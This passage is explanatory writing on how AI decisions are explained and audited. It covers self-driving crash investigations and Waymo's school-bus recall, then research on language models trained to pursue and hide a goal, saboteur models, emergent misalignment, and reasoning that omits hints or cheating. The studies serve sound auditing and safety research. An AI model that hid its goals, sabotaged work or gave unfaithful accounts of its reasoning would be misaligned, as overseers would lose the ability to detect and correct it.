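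Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. It also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

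Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. The simulated car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case it already knew about. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show how often false alarms would occur at 45 mph.

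The timeline explains only part of the error. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks, but the records don't show why the software kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". People could read the data passed between the software's stages more easily than the processing inside each stage. The records also didn't show why Uber had chosen to rely on one operator, so investigators had to examine how the company was run.

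### Separate modules or a single network

Engineers describe designs like Uber's as modular. The alternative is to train one neural network to do the whole job. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia described a network that took images from a front camera and produced steering commands. It learned by imitating recordings of human drivers, and nobody programmed it to look for lanes or label objects.

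A single network trained on whole journeys has an advantage over modules because it can learn to use whatever information improves the driving. It needs no rule like the one Uber's engineers wrote, which discarded the woman's earlier positions. But if such a network had been driving in Tempe, its records might have shown only the camera images going in and the steering and braking commands coming out. Investigators would have known that the car failed to brake, but they would not have found an entry labelled "stationary". The modular design caused part of the error but also made it much easier to diagnose.

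Engineers can investigate a single network by experiment. In 2017 the Nvidia team used a post hoc method to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the steering, such as lane markings and the edges of parked cars. When they shifted only those parts sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. It changed much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted parts affected the steering, though it doesn't show how the network represented them.

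Some newer designs fall between the two. UniAD, which Chinese researchers presented in 2023, has separate parts for tracking objects, predicting their paths and planning, but trains them together. People can inspect its tracks and predictions. But the parts pass each other lists of learned numbers rather than plain labels, so a correct-looking track doesn't guarantee that the planner used it properly.

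### Cars that write out their reasons

Nvidia's Alpamayo, released in January 2026, produces a planned path and a written reason for it, such as that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is stepping into the road. These written reasons would have been much easier to read than Uber's records. But if they don't match what actually determines the car's path, they could mislead an investigator.

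Nvidia's researchers tested whether a driving model's written reasoning matched the path it planned. Their software translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or turning left, and checks whether the text describes the same ones. Training that rewarded this agreement, among other things, improved it by 37% and raised the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, by 45%. The model also planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, so learning to write reasons seems to help with driving.

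The check on manoeuvres can catch a car that writes "brake" while planning to accelerate, but it can't show whether the stated reason is the real one. About a second and a half before impact in the Tempe crash, the Uber car was already slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The sentence "slowing for the cyclist ahead" would have matched the car's movement but been false. A better test would be to remove the cyclist from the recorded scene and see whether the car still slowed. Until researchers have run many tests of that kind, Alpamayo's sentences are useful clues for an investigator but weak evidence of what caused a manoeuvre.

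### Why Waymo cars kept passing school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one of them driving around a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

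The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the car-safety researcher Koopman suspects many more went unseen in places where buses have no cameras.

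Waymo's own monitoring also picked up a case on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated the rising number of such events. The company gave its diagnosis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

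This clearly explains an error that may have required both the feature for making way and the new prediction method. The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour, and the prediction method may have worked well in other traffic. Waymo sent a correction to all the cars between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no visits to a garage.

The district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). They are weak evidence that the repair failed, since they apparently happened before the update had reached every car. A violation on 1 December, which Reuters reported in an article held by the AI Incident Database, is stronger evidence. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. "After that, they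 had another two or three violations," a district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

The NTSB began its own investigation and has published details of one later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

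This error had a different cause from the autumn ones, though it looked the same from the street. In the cases covered by the recall, the software had wrongly calculated that the car should move, whereas here a person gave it wrong information. Correcting the first fault would not prevent the second. There may have been other causes too. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, the earliest on 25 September, but Austin's violations began in August, before most cars had the faulty release. Counting violations can reveal a problem, but to fix it, a company has to diagnose the cases one by one.

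Austin's assistant police chief for schools, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". A software repair can change thousands of cars in two weeks, while a ticket changes only one driver's behaviour. That speed is a great advantage if the diagnosis is right, but a faulty release can spread just as quickly.

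### What the public could find out

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, and the agency will examine what caused them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

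The public has learned a good deal about the first fault, because American law requires a recall report and Waymo wrote its report in language a parent could follow. But the explanation comes from the company, and a parent can't check it against the cars' records. The regulator can demand more, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each violation and to supply video, the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If these don't fully explain the behaviour, Waymo has to show what else influenced the decision.

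That is a request for faithful explanations and evidence to check them against. However, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's public summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Without that total and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or tell whether it fell after the repair.

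A fuller public account may take a long time. The NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash after 20 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report on those incidents to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's engineers, who had access to the cars' data, wrote a correction within weeks. Outside investigators may be more independent, but the cars will make many more journeys before they publish their findings.

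### Recording decisions for later investigation

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the system's relevant internal states. They argued that without such a record, investigators may not discover why a robot caused an accident, and nobody can be properly held to account.

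The Tempe car's ordinary crash recorders, fitted by Volvo at the factory, stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, mostly on the car's own motion. Investigators could use them to find the car's speed, but not to learn that its software had labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle. A recorder triggered by an impact would have saved nothing about Waymo's school bus violations, because none of those in its recall report involved a collision.

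A black-box recorder is useful even for a single network whose internal states nobody can read. If it stores the exact inputs and the software version, engineers can rerun the decision, change one thing in the scene and see whether the output changes. The pneumonia team could have run a similar experiment on its neural network. The cameras also record passengers and passers-by, so someone must decide how long to keep the data and who may see it.

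IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A system can score high for one audience and low for another. For users, level 1 requires little more than documentation. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation.

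If the Waymo taxi had met level 3 of the transparency standard, a passenger could have asked why it had driven past a school bus. "I was blocking the bus" might have been a faithful answer, and it would have revealed the fault. A level 4 system might have revealed the fault before any child was near the car, if someone had asked what it would do when a bus stopped ahead. But passengers cannot check such answers, so the standard's levels for investigators matter too. The standard measures how transparent a system is, not how well it drives, and is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

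### Crash rates and public trust

Despite its problems with school buses, Waymo has a strong crash record. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo more recently told The Independent that its cars have "12x fewer" such crashes than human benchmarks, which is about the same reduction.

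In a survey from the same month by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, 61% said they would be afraid to, and the rest were unsure. The comparison is not evidence that the public is wrong, or that a good record can't earn trust without explanations.

The crash study covers one company in a few cities, while drivers across the country answered the survey about self-driving vehicles in general, including those of companies with worse records. Most of those drivers had probably never ridden in one or seen the crash figures, so their answers don't show how people respond to a good record once they know it. The answers also don't show what people would do if a driverless taxi were the quickest way home. To separate the effects of performance and explanation, researchers would have to vary both, as Sunny tried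 to do in the simulated loan office.

Crash rates also leave out some of what people want to know. American drivers kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, which is too little driving to compare death rates. The school-bus violations in the recall caused no collisions, so they don't appear in any crash statistic. A parent in Austin who has watched the videos has a reason for distrust that the crash rate doesn't address.

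## Finding a hidden goal in a language model with and without inside access

Investigators of the Tempe crash could read labels such as "bicycle" in the car's records. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, contains long lists of numbers without such labels. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether auditors could still find out what goal a model had learned. The researchers had planted the goal themselves, so they could check the auditors' answers.

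### A model trained to please a flawed scorer

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model gives high scores to answers with odd features, the chatbot can learn to produce those features instead of what its users want. Marks and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

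*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. First, the model learned from invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do harm, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

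*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a freely available model, Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also came to act on five preferences that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, since dozens of separately learned habits would not explain the new ones.

That goal included secrecy, because one of the invented preferences was for answers that don't admit to flaws in a chatbot's training. In one conversation, the replicated model gave a percentage and then unnecessarily repeated it as odds. When the user asked why, an early version attributed this to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After training in concealment, the model gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, calling the format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I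 find helpful".

### Three of four teams found the goal

Four teams of researchers who did not know the goal then investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does, and samples of its training data. The fourth could only converse with the model through a programming interface. The three teams with inside access found the goal, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

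The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck.

Anthropic's researchers found a weakness in the model's secrecy that anyone could exploit without inside access. They had trained the model to hide its goal when writing the assistant's side of a conversation, but not the user's side. When they had it write the user's next message, it revealed something about the reward model's biases in 1.2% of samples. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour, it did so in 11.4%. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, both methods almost always failed after concealment training.

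### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for looking inside the model was the sparse autoencoder. For each word or part of a word that a language model processes, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list usually means little, because the network spreads each idea over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

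activation ≈ *s*₁ × feature₁ + *s*₂ × feature₂ + …

Each *s* is the strength of one feature, and nearly all are zero. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original numbers closely while using few features.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers (real activations have thousands) and the dictionary has only four features. All the figures here are invented.

| Feature | Pattern |
|---|---|
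| Recipes | (1, 1, 0) |
| Chocolate | (2, 0, 1) |
| Contracts | (0, 1, 2) |
| French | (1, 0, 2) |

If the activation is (5, 3, 1), the autoencoder can rewrite it as 3 × recipes + 1 × chocolate, since (3, 3, 0) + (2, 0, 1) = (5, 3, 1). No other pair of features in the table gives this result. An auditor who finds the chocolate feature active while the model answers a question about omelettes can then investigate why.

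The autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label, which may be wrong or too narrow. In the replicated model, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added pointless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, all preferences from the invented study. In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry. They did not run an audit with it, so they don't know whether it would have led anyone to the goal.

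### Did the features or the training data reveal the goal?

The teams used features partly to find the right training documents. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* reports that auditors used features to find the invented documents in cases where searching the data by meaning had failed. In other cases, searching alone gave similar results.

Human teams can play the game only once, because they then know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it repeatedly in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent that could converse with the model, search its training data and examine its internals found the goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the internal tools and the data search were important to finding the goal.

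However, the inside tools seem to have depended on the data too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. They suggest the autoencoder may have been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. In their own tests, an autoencoder trained only on general text did not reliably help.

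Searching the right data was very effective by itself. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or a similar phrase. They did better than agents that could search all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the fault to be there.

Most of the success in this game therefore seems to have come from access to the training data, and features were one way to find the relevant documents. That is discouraging for auditors who can't see the data, or who are looking for a fault that no particular document caused. Outside auditors usually can't look inside a model before its release either, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* notes.

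A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, did better without the training data. It uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no training data found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they found it in less than 3%, even with other tools for looking inside the network. This is the best evidence from the game that inside access alone can reveal a hidden goal, although the agents usually failed.

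These descriptions are post hoc explanations, and some are false. Nothing in the training directly rewards faithfulness, and one description included a quotation about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. The model was writing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, and the same description suggested that it was going to end the next line with "rabbit". To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description did reflect, if imperfectly, something that influenced the rhyme.

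### Comparing tools on 56 models

One planted goal is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which gave 56 models.

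An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model, and it usually had one more tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden goal, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to conversation | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
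| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer someone else began | No | 51.6% |
| Results of standard automated tests | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, these tools did no better than conversation alone, partly because agents seldom used them well.

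The five inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker concealment training. On the models with stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders added little for any group of models, though they helped in individual cases. When a model was biased against AI regulation, agents found the bias in one of 16 attempts by conversation, in eight with an autoencoder, and in 15 with the helper model writing the beginnings of answers.

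A tool can also give agents a correct clue that they don't use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool for increasing honesty did worse because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agents spent their time on false leads.

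These results seem to conflict with the original game, in which the team limited to conversation lost. The results may differ partly because of what counts as outside access. Having the model continue raw text or write the user's message requires no view of the network, but a normal chat window doesn't allow either. The tasks also differed. Many of the agents in *AuditBench* only had to discover a behaviour, and some behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious in ordinary answers. Auditors in the original game had to diagnose the single goal behind dozens of odd habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool did not significantly increase the number of habits agents discovered, but it did help agents connect a habit to the goal. Inside access may therefore be more useful for diagnosing a goal than for discovering behaviours.

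Transcripts can be enough to find faults that a model doesn't hide. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to avoid detection. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and two harmless ones. A researcher then read selected transcripts and correctly sorted all five models within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

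An auditor can also raise false alarms. The scoring in *AuditBench* didn't penalise the nine other guesses, but a company that investigated ten suspected faults for every real one would waste a lot of effort. In Rosu and Wang's *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI auditors trained with simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings. Training them by comparing pairs of investigations worked better, and including harmless models in the training kept false alarms low. A small model trained this way matched a much stronger one on the paper's combined measure of audit quality, so audits by conversation can still improve.

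### Finding and changing a "toxic persona"

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study a fault they already knew about (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

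They looked for the cause in three steps:

- They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after the bad training, and measured how much more active each of 2.1 million features had become.
- They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and added each one to the original model's activations, to see which produced bad answers.
- They kept the ten with the strongest effect and read the texts in which those features were most active.

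The strongest feature was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm.

Changing a feature in this way, which researchers call steering, uses simple arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + *k* × feature

The original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character when *k* was positive, and the badly trained models gave fewer malicious answers when *k* was negative. This is stronger evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering with these features made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned and brought badly trained models almost back to normal.

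Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. A villain is likely to give bad car advice, so training the model on bad car advice makes it more likely to act like a villain in other ways too. This would explain why a narrow fault spread so widely, but the researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviour.

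### How little training repaired the model

The model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code needed very little retraining. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were still misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned.

The retraining did not use the toxic persona feature, so someone who had never looked inside the model could have collected good examples and repaired it in the same way. The feature was more useful for diagnosis and might also help with discovery. It was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers to the test questions showed no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending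 on the subject.

Steering has side effects. If *k* is too large, the model stops making sense, so Wang and colleagues limited *k* to values at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. That rate may be acceptable in an experiment, but not in a product. Suppressing the toxic persona feature might also leave some of the fault in place, because strengthening it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, which other features could cause.

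This repair was incomplete too. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects but had not fully removed the habit of writing insecure code. The researchers tested the repaired models on prepared questions, whereas it took newly trained attackers to show that KataGo's repairs were incomplete.

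### Are planted faults easier to find?

Researchers can check an audit's findings against a fault they planted, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note in *AuditBench* that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. The OpenAI team knew what bad behaviour to look for, could produce it easily and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. Auditors looking for an unknown fault may have none of these advantages.

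A tool that describes a model's activations in words has helped researchers trace at least one fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the answer began, as though the user were really a Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

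Discovering that fault took no special tool, since anyone who got a Russian answer could see that something was wrong. But Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore developing ways to monitor activations directly, so that inside tools can help discover faults as well as diagnose them.

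## What explaining an AI agent's decisions requires

Audits are for systems that can't be relied on to explain their own decisions. Designers can also try to build an AI agent that records its reasons as it works and gives them to anyone who asks. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) called this ability explainable agency in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They had in mind agents that receive instructions, work alone for a long time and answer questions afterwards, such as a military robot debriefed after a mission. They expected explaining this work afterwards to be far harder than explaining single choices as they arise.

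### Four things an agent should be able to explain

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a clinic by 3:00. It can cross a footbridge (10 minutes), go through an underpass (12 minutes) or follow the main road (20 minutes). It leaves for the footbridge at 2:30, finds it closed at 2:34, gets back to the pharmacy at 2:38 and takes the road, arriving at 2:58.

Langley and colleagues want an agent to explain the choices it made while planning, including the options it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one. The robot would list the three routes with their expected times and say it chose the footbridge because that route was the fastest.

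The agent should also report what it did, in as much detail as the listener needs. A nurse may only want to know that the medicine arrived at 2:58 by the main road, while an engineer may want to know every turn and stop, and which part of the plan each one served.

When events depart from the plan, the agent should explain what changed and how it adapted. The robot expected to cross the bridge but found a fence across it. Heavy rain had started by then, and the underpass floods in heavy rain, so it took the road. If someone asks, the robot should be able to suggest what would have been better in hindsight, which was taking the road at 2:30 and arriving at 2:50, and say what it would have done in other circumstances, such as using the underpass on a dry day.

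Finally, the agent has to put all this in terms people use. The robot's navigation program may represent the fence as a block of occupied squares on a grid, but the nurse needs to hear that the bridge was closed.

Such an account would also help engineers correct errors. If the bridge was open but the robot had mistaken a shadow for a fence, its report would include that false belief, and an engineer could check it against the camera image.

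To give these explanations, an agent needs concepts that match people's, a memory of its decisions and a way to find the relevant part of that memory. The memory must include the options the agent rejected. A log of the robot's positions would show it turning round at 2:34 but would not include the underpass, because the robot never went there. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities, though they thought much of the necessary technology existed.

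Langley's later paper, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), argues that to explain a decision, an agent has to generate its reasons while it is deciding, store them, retrieve the ones relevant to a question and communicate them without needless detail. On this view, a plausible story made up afterwards should not count as an explanation. The same applies to social rules. A driver who runs red lights with a dying passenger can explain that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic laws. An agent could honestly give that defence only if it had weighed the two when it chose.

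Langley concludes that agents should make decisions transparently, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. This standard requires faithful explanations, and it would rule out most of the AI agents people use in 2026.

### Answering "why this rather than that?"

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. A contrastive explanation answers that question. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents can work one out from their own records because they store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly.

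Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how this works for an agent that fetches coffee. Its plans form a tree. The goal of getting coffee branches into three options:

- The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and the agent needs a staff card to get it.
- The office of a colleague called Ann has better free coffee, but only when Ann is in.
- A shop sells good coffee at a high price.

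The kitchen option branches again, because the agent can use its own card or borrow a colleague's. For each choice, the program needs information about which conditions held and which branch the agent took.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money and a colleague's card is available. The agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone then asks why it got its own card, the program collects the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that made the action possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options. This gives six reasons. If the person instead asks why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, the program keeps only the reasons that bear on that choice.

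| Reason in the full answer | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|
| The agent's goal was to get coffee from the kitchen | No |
| A staff card was available | No |
| Ann was out | No |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |
| The agent had its own card | Yes |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The first four reasons explain why the agent went to the kitchen, where it would have gone with either card. In 1,000 randomly generated plan trees, Winikoff found that contrastive answers also stay short as plans get more complicated. The typical answer hardly grew once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

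The conditions in such an answer are the ones the agent checked when it chose, so this part of the explanation is faithful. The preferences are less certain. In the basic version, the program infers a preference whenever the agent took one available option over another, so if the agent picked at random, the stated preference would be false. Designers can avoid this by recording how the agent valued each option, and Winikoff notes that the method can be extended to include such values.

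### An experiment with full, contrastive and no explanations

Winikoff also tested these explanations on people, who read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations of what the system had done, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone), but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none. For the drone, it was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.5 with none. With full explanations, both medians were between 3.0 and 3.2. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the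 system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

When people saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the last two. A contrastive answer may disappoint someone who had a different alternative in mind. In one scenario, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. It therefore didn't answer anyone who wondered why the robot had flipped it at that moment. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

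The evidence on trust is fairly weak. Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed, and excluding people based on the outcome being measured can distort a comparison between groups. The systems in the scenarios also behaved well, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations help people notice a bad decision. A study of driverless cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, comes closer to testing this. Contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding of the car, but made them better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

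### Why language-model agents are different

Most new AI agents use a language model instead of an explicit tree of plans. The model reads its instructions and a history of the task, then writes some reasoning and a command, such as a request for the weather forecast. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before it writes the next command. A long task may take hundreds of these cycles.

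The software can log every command and result, so recording what the agent did is easy. Recording its reasons is harder, because the model has no stored list of beliefs and preferences behind its choices. Those choices come from calculations inside a neural network, and even tools that identify the network's features show only part of what the calculations do. For most purposes, the agent's reasons exist only as text that the model writes.

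An explanation that the model writes after someone asks for its reasons is post hoc, and it may be a guess much like an outsider's. Reasoning that the model writes before acting, known as a chain of thought, is more likely to be faithful because it is part of the model's input when the model chooses a command, so it can affect the choice.

Researchers can measure that effect. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

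An AI agent's reasoning can affect its choice and still omit something that affected the choice more. For example, a delivery robot's reasoning might leave out a passing remark in its instructions that the manager likes a certain road, even if that remark influenced its route more than the reasons it gave.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for omissions of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test has four steps:

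- Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
- Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that an expert believes it is C.
- If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
- Read the model's reasoning to see whether it admits using the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. According to Young's summary, the rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Chen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for giving the answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This result is the most worrying for agents, because developers often train agents by rewarding success, and an agent that has found a way to cheat may leave this out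 of its reasoning.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models and were 69.7% overall. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones. Rates also differed considerably among the five kinds of hint that consisted of text.

| Hint | Answers influenced | Reasoning admits the hint |
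|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it more often if it resembled cheating than if it put social pressure on them. If the same is true of agents, their stated reasoning will be a poor guide to whether they are simply agreeing with the user or with their own earlier answers. A reviewer has little reason to suspect these influences, because they don't look improper.

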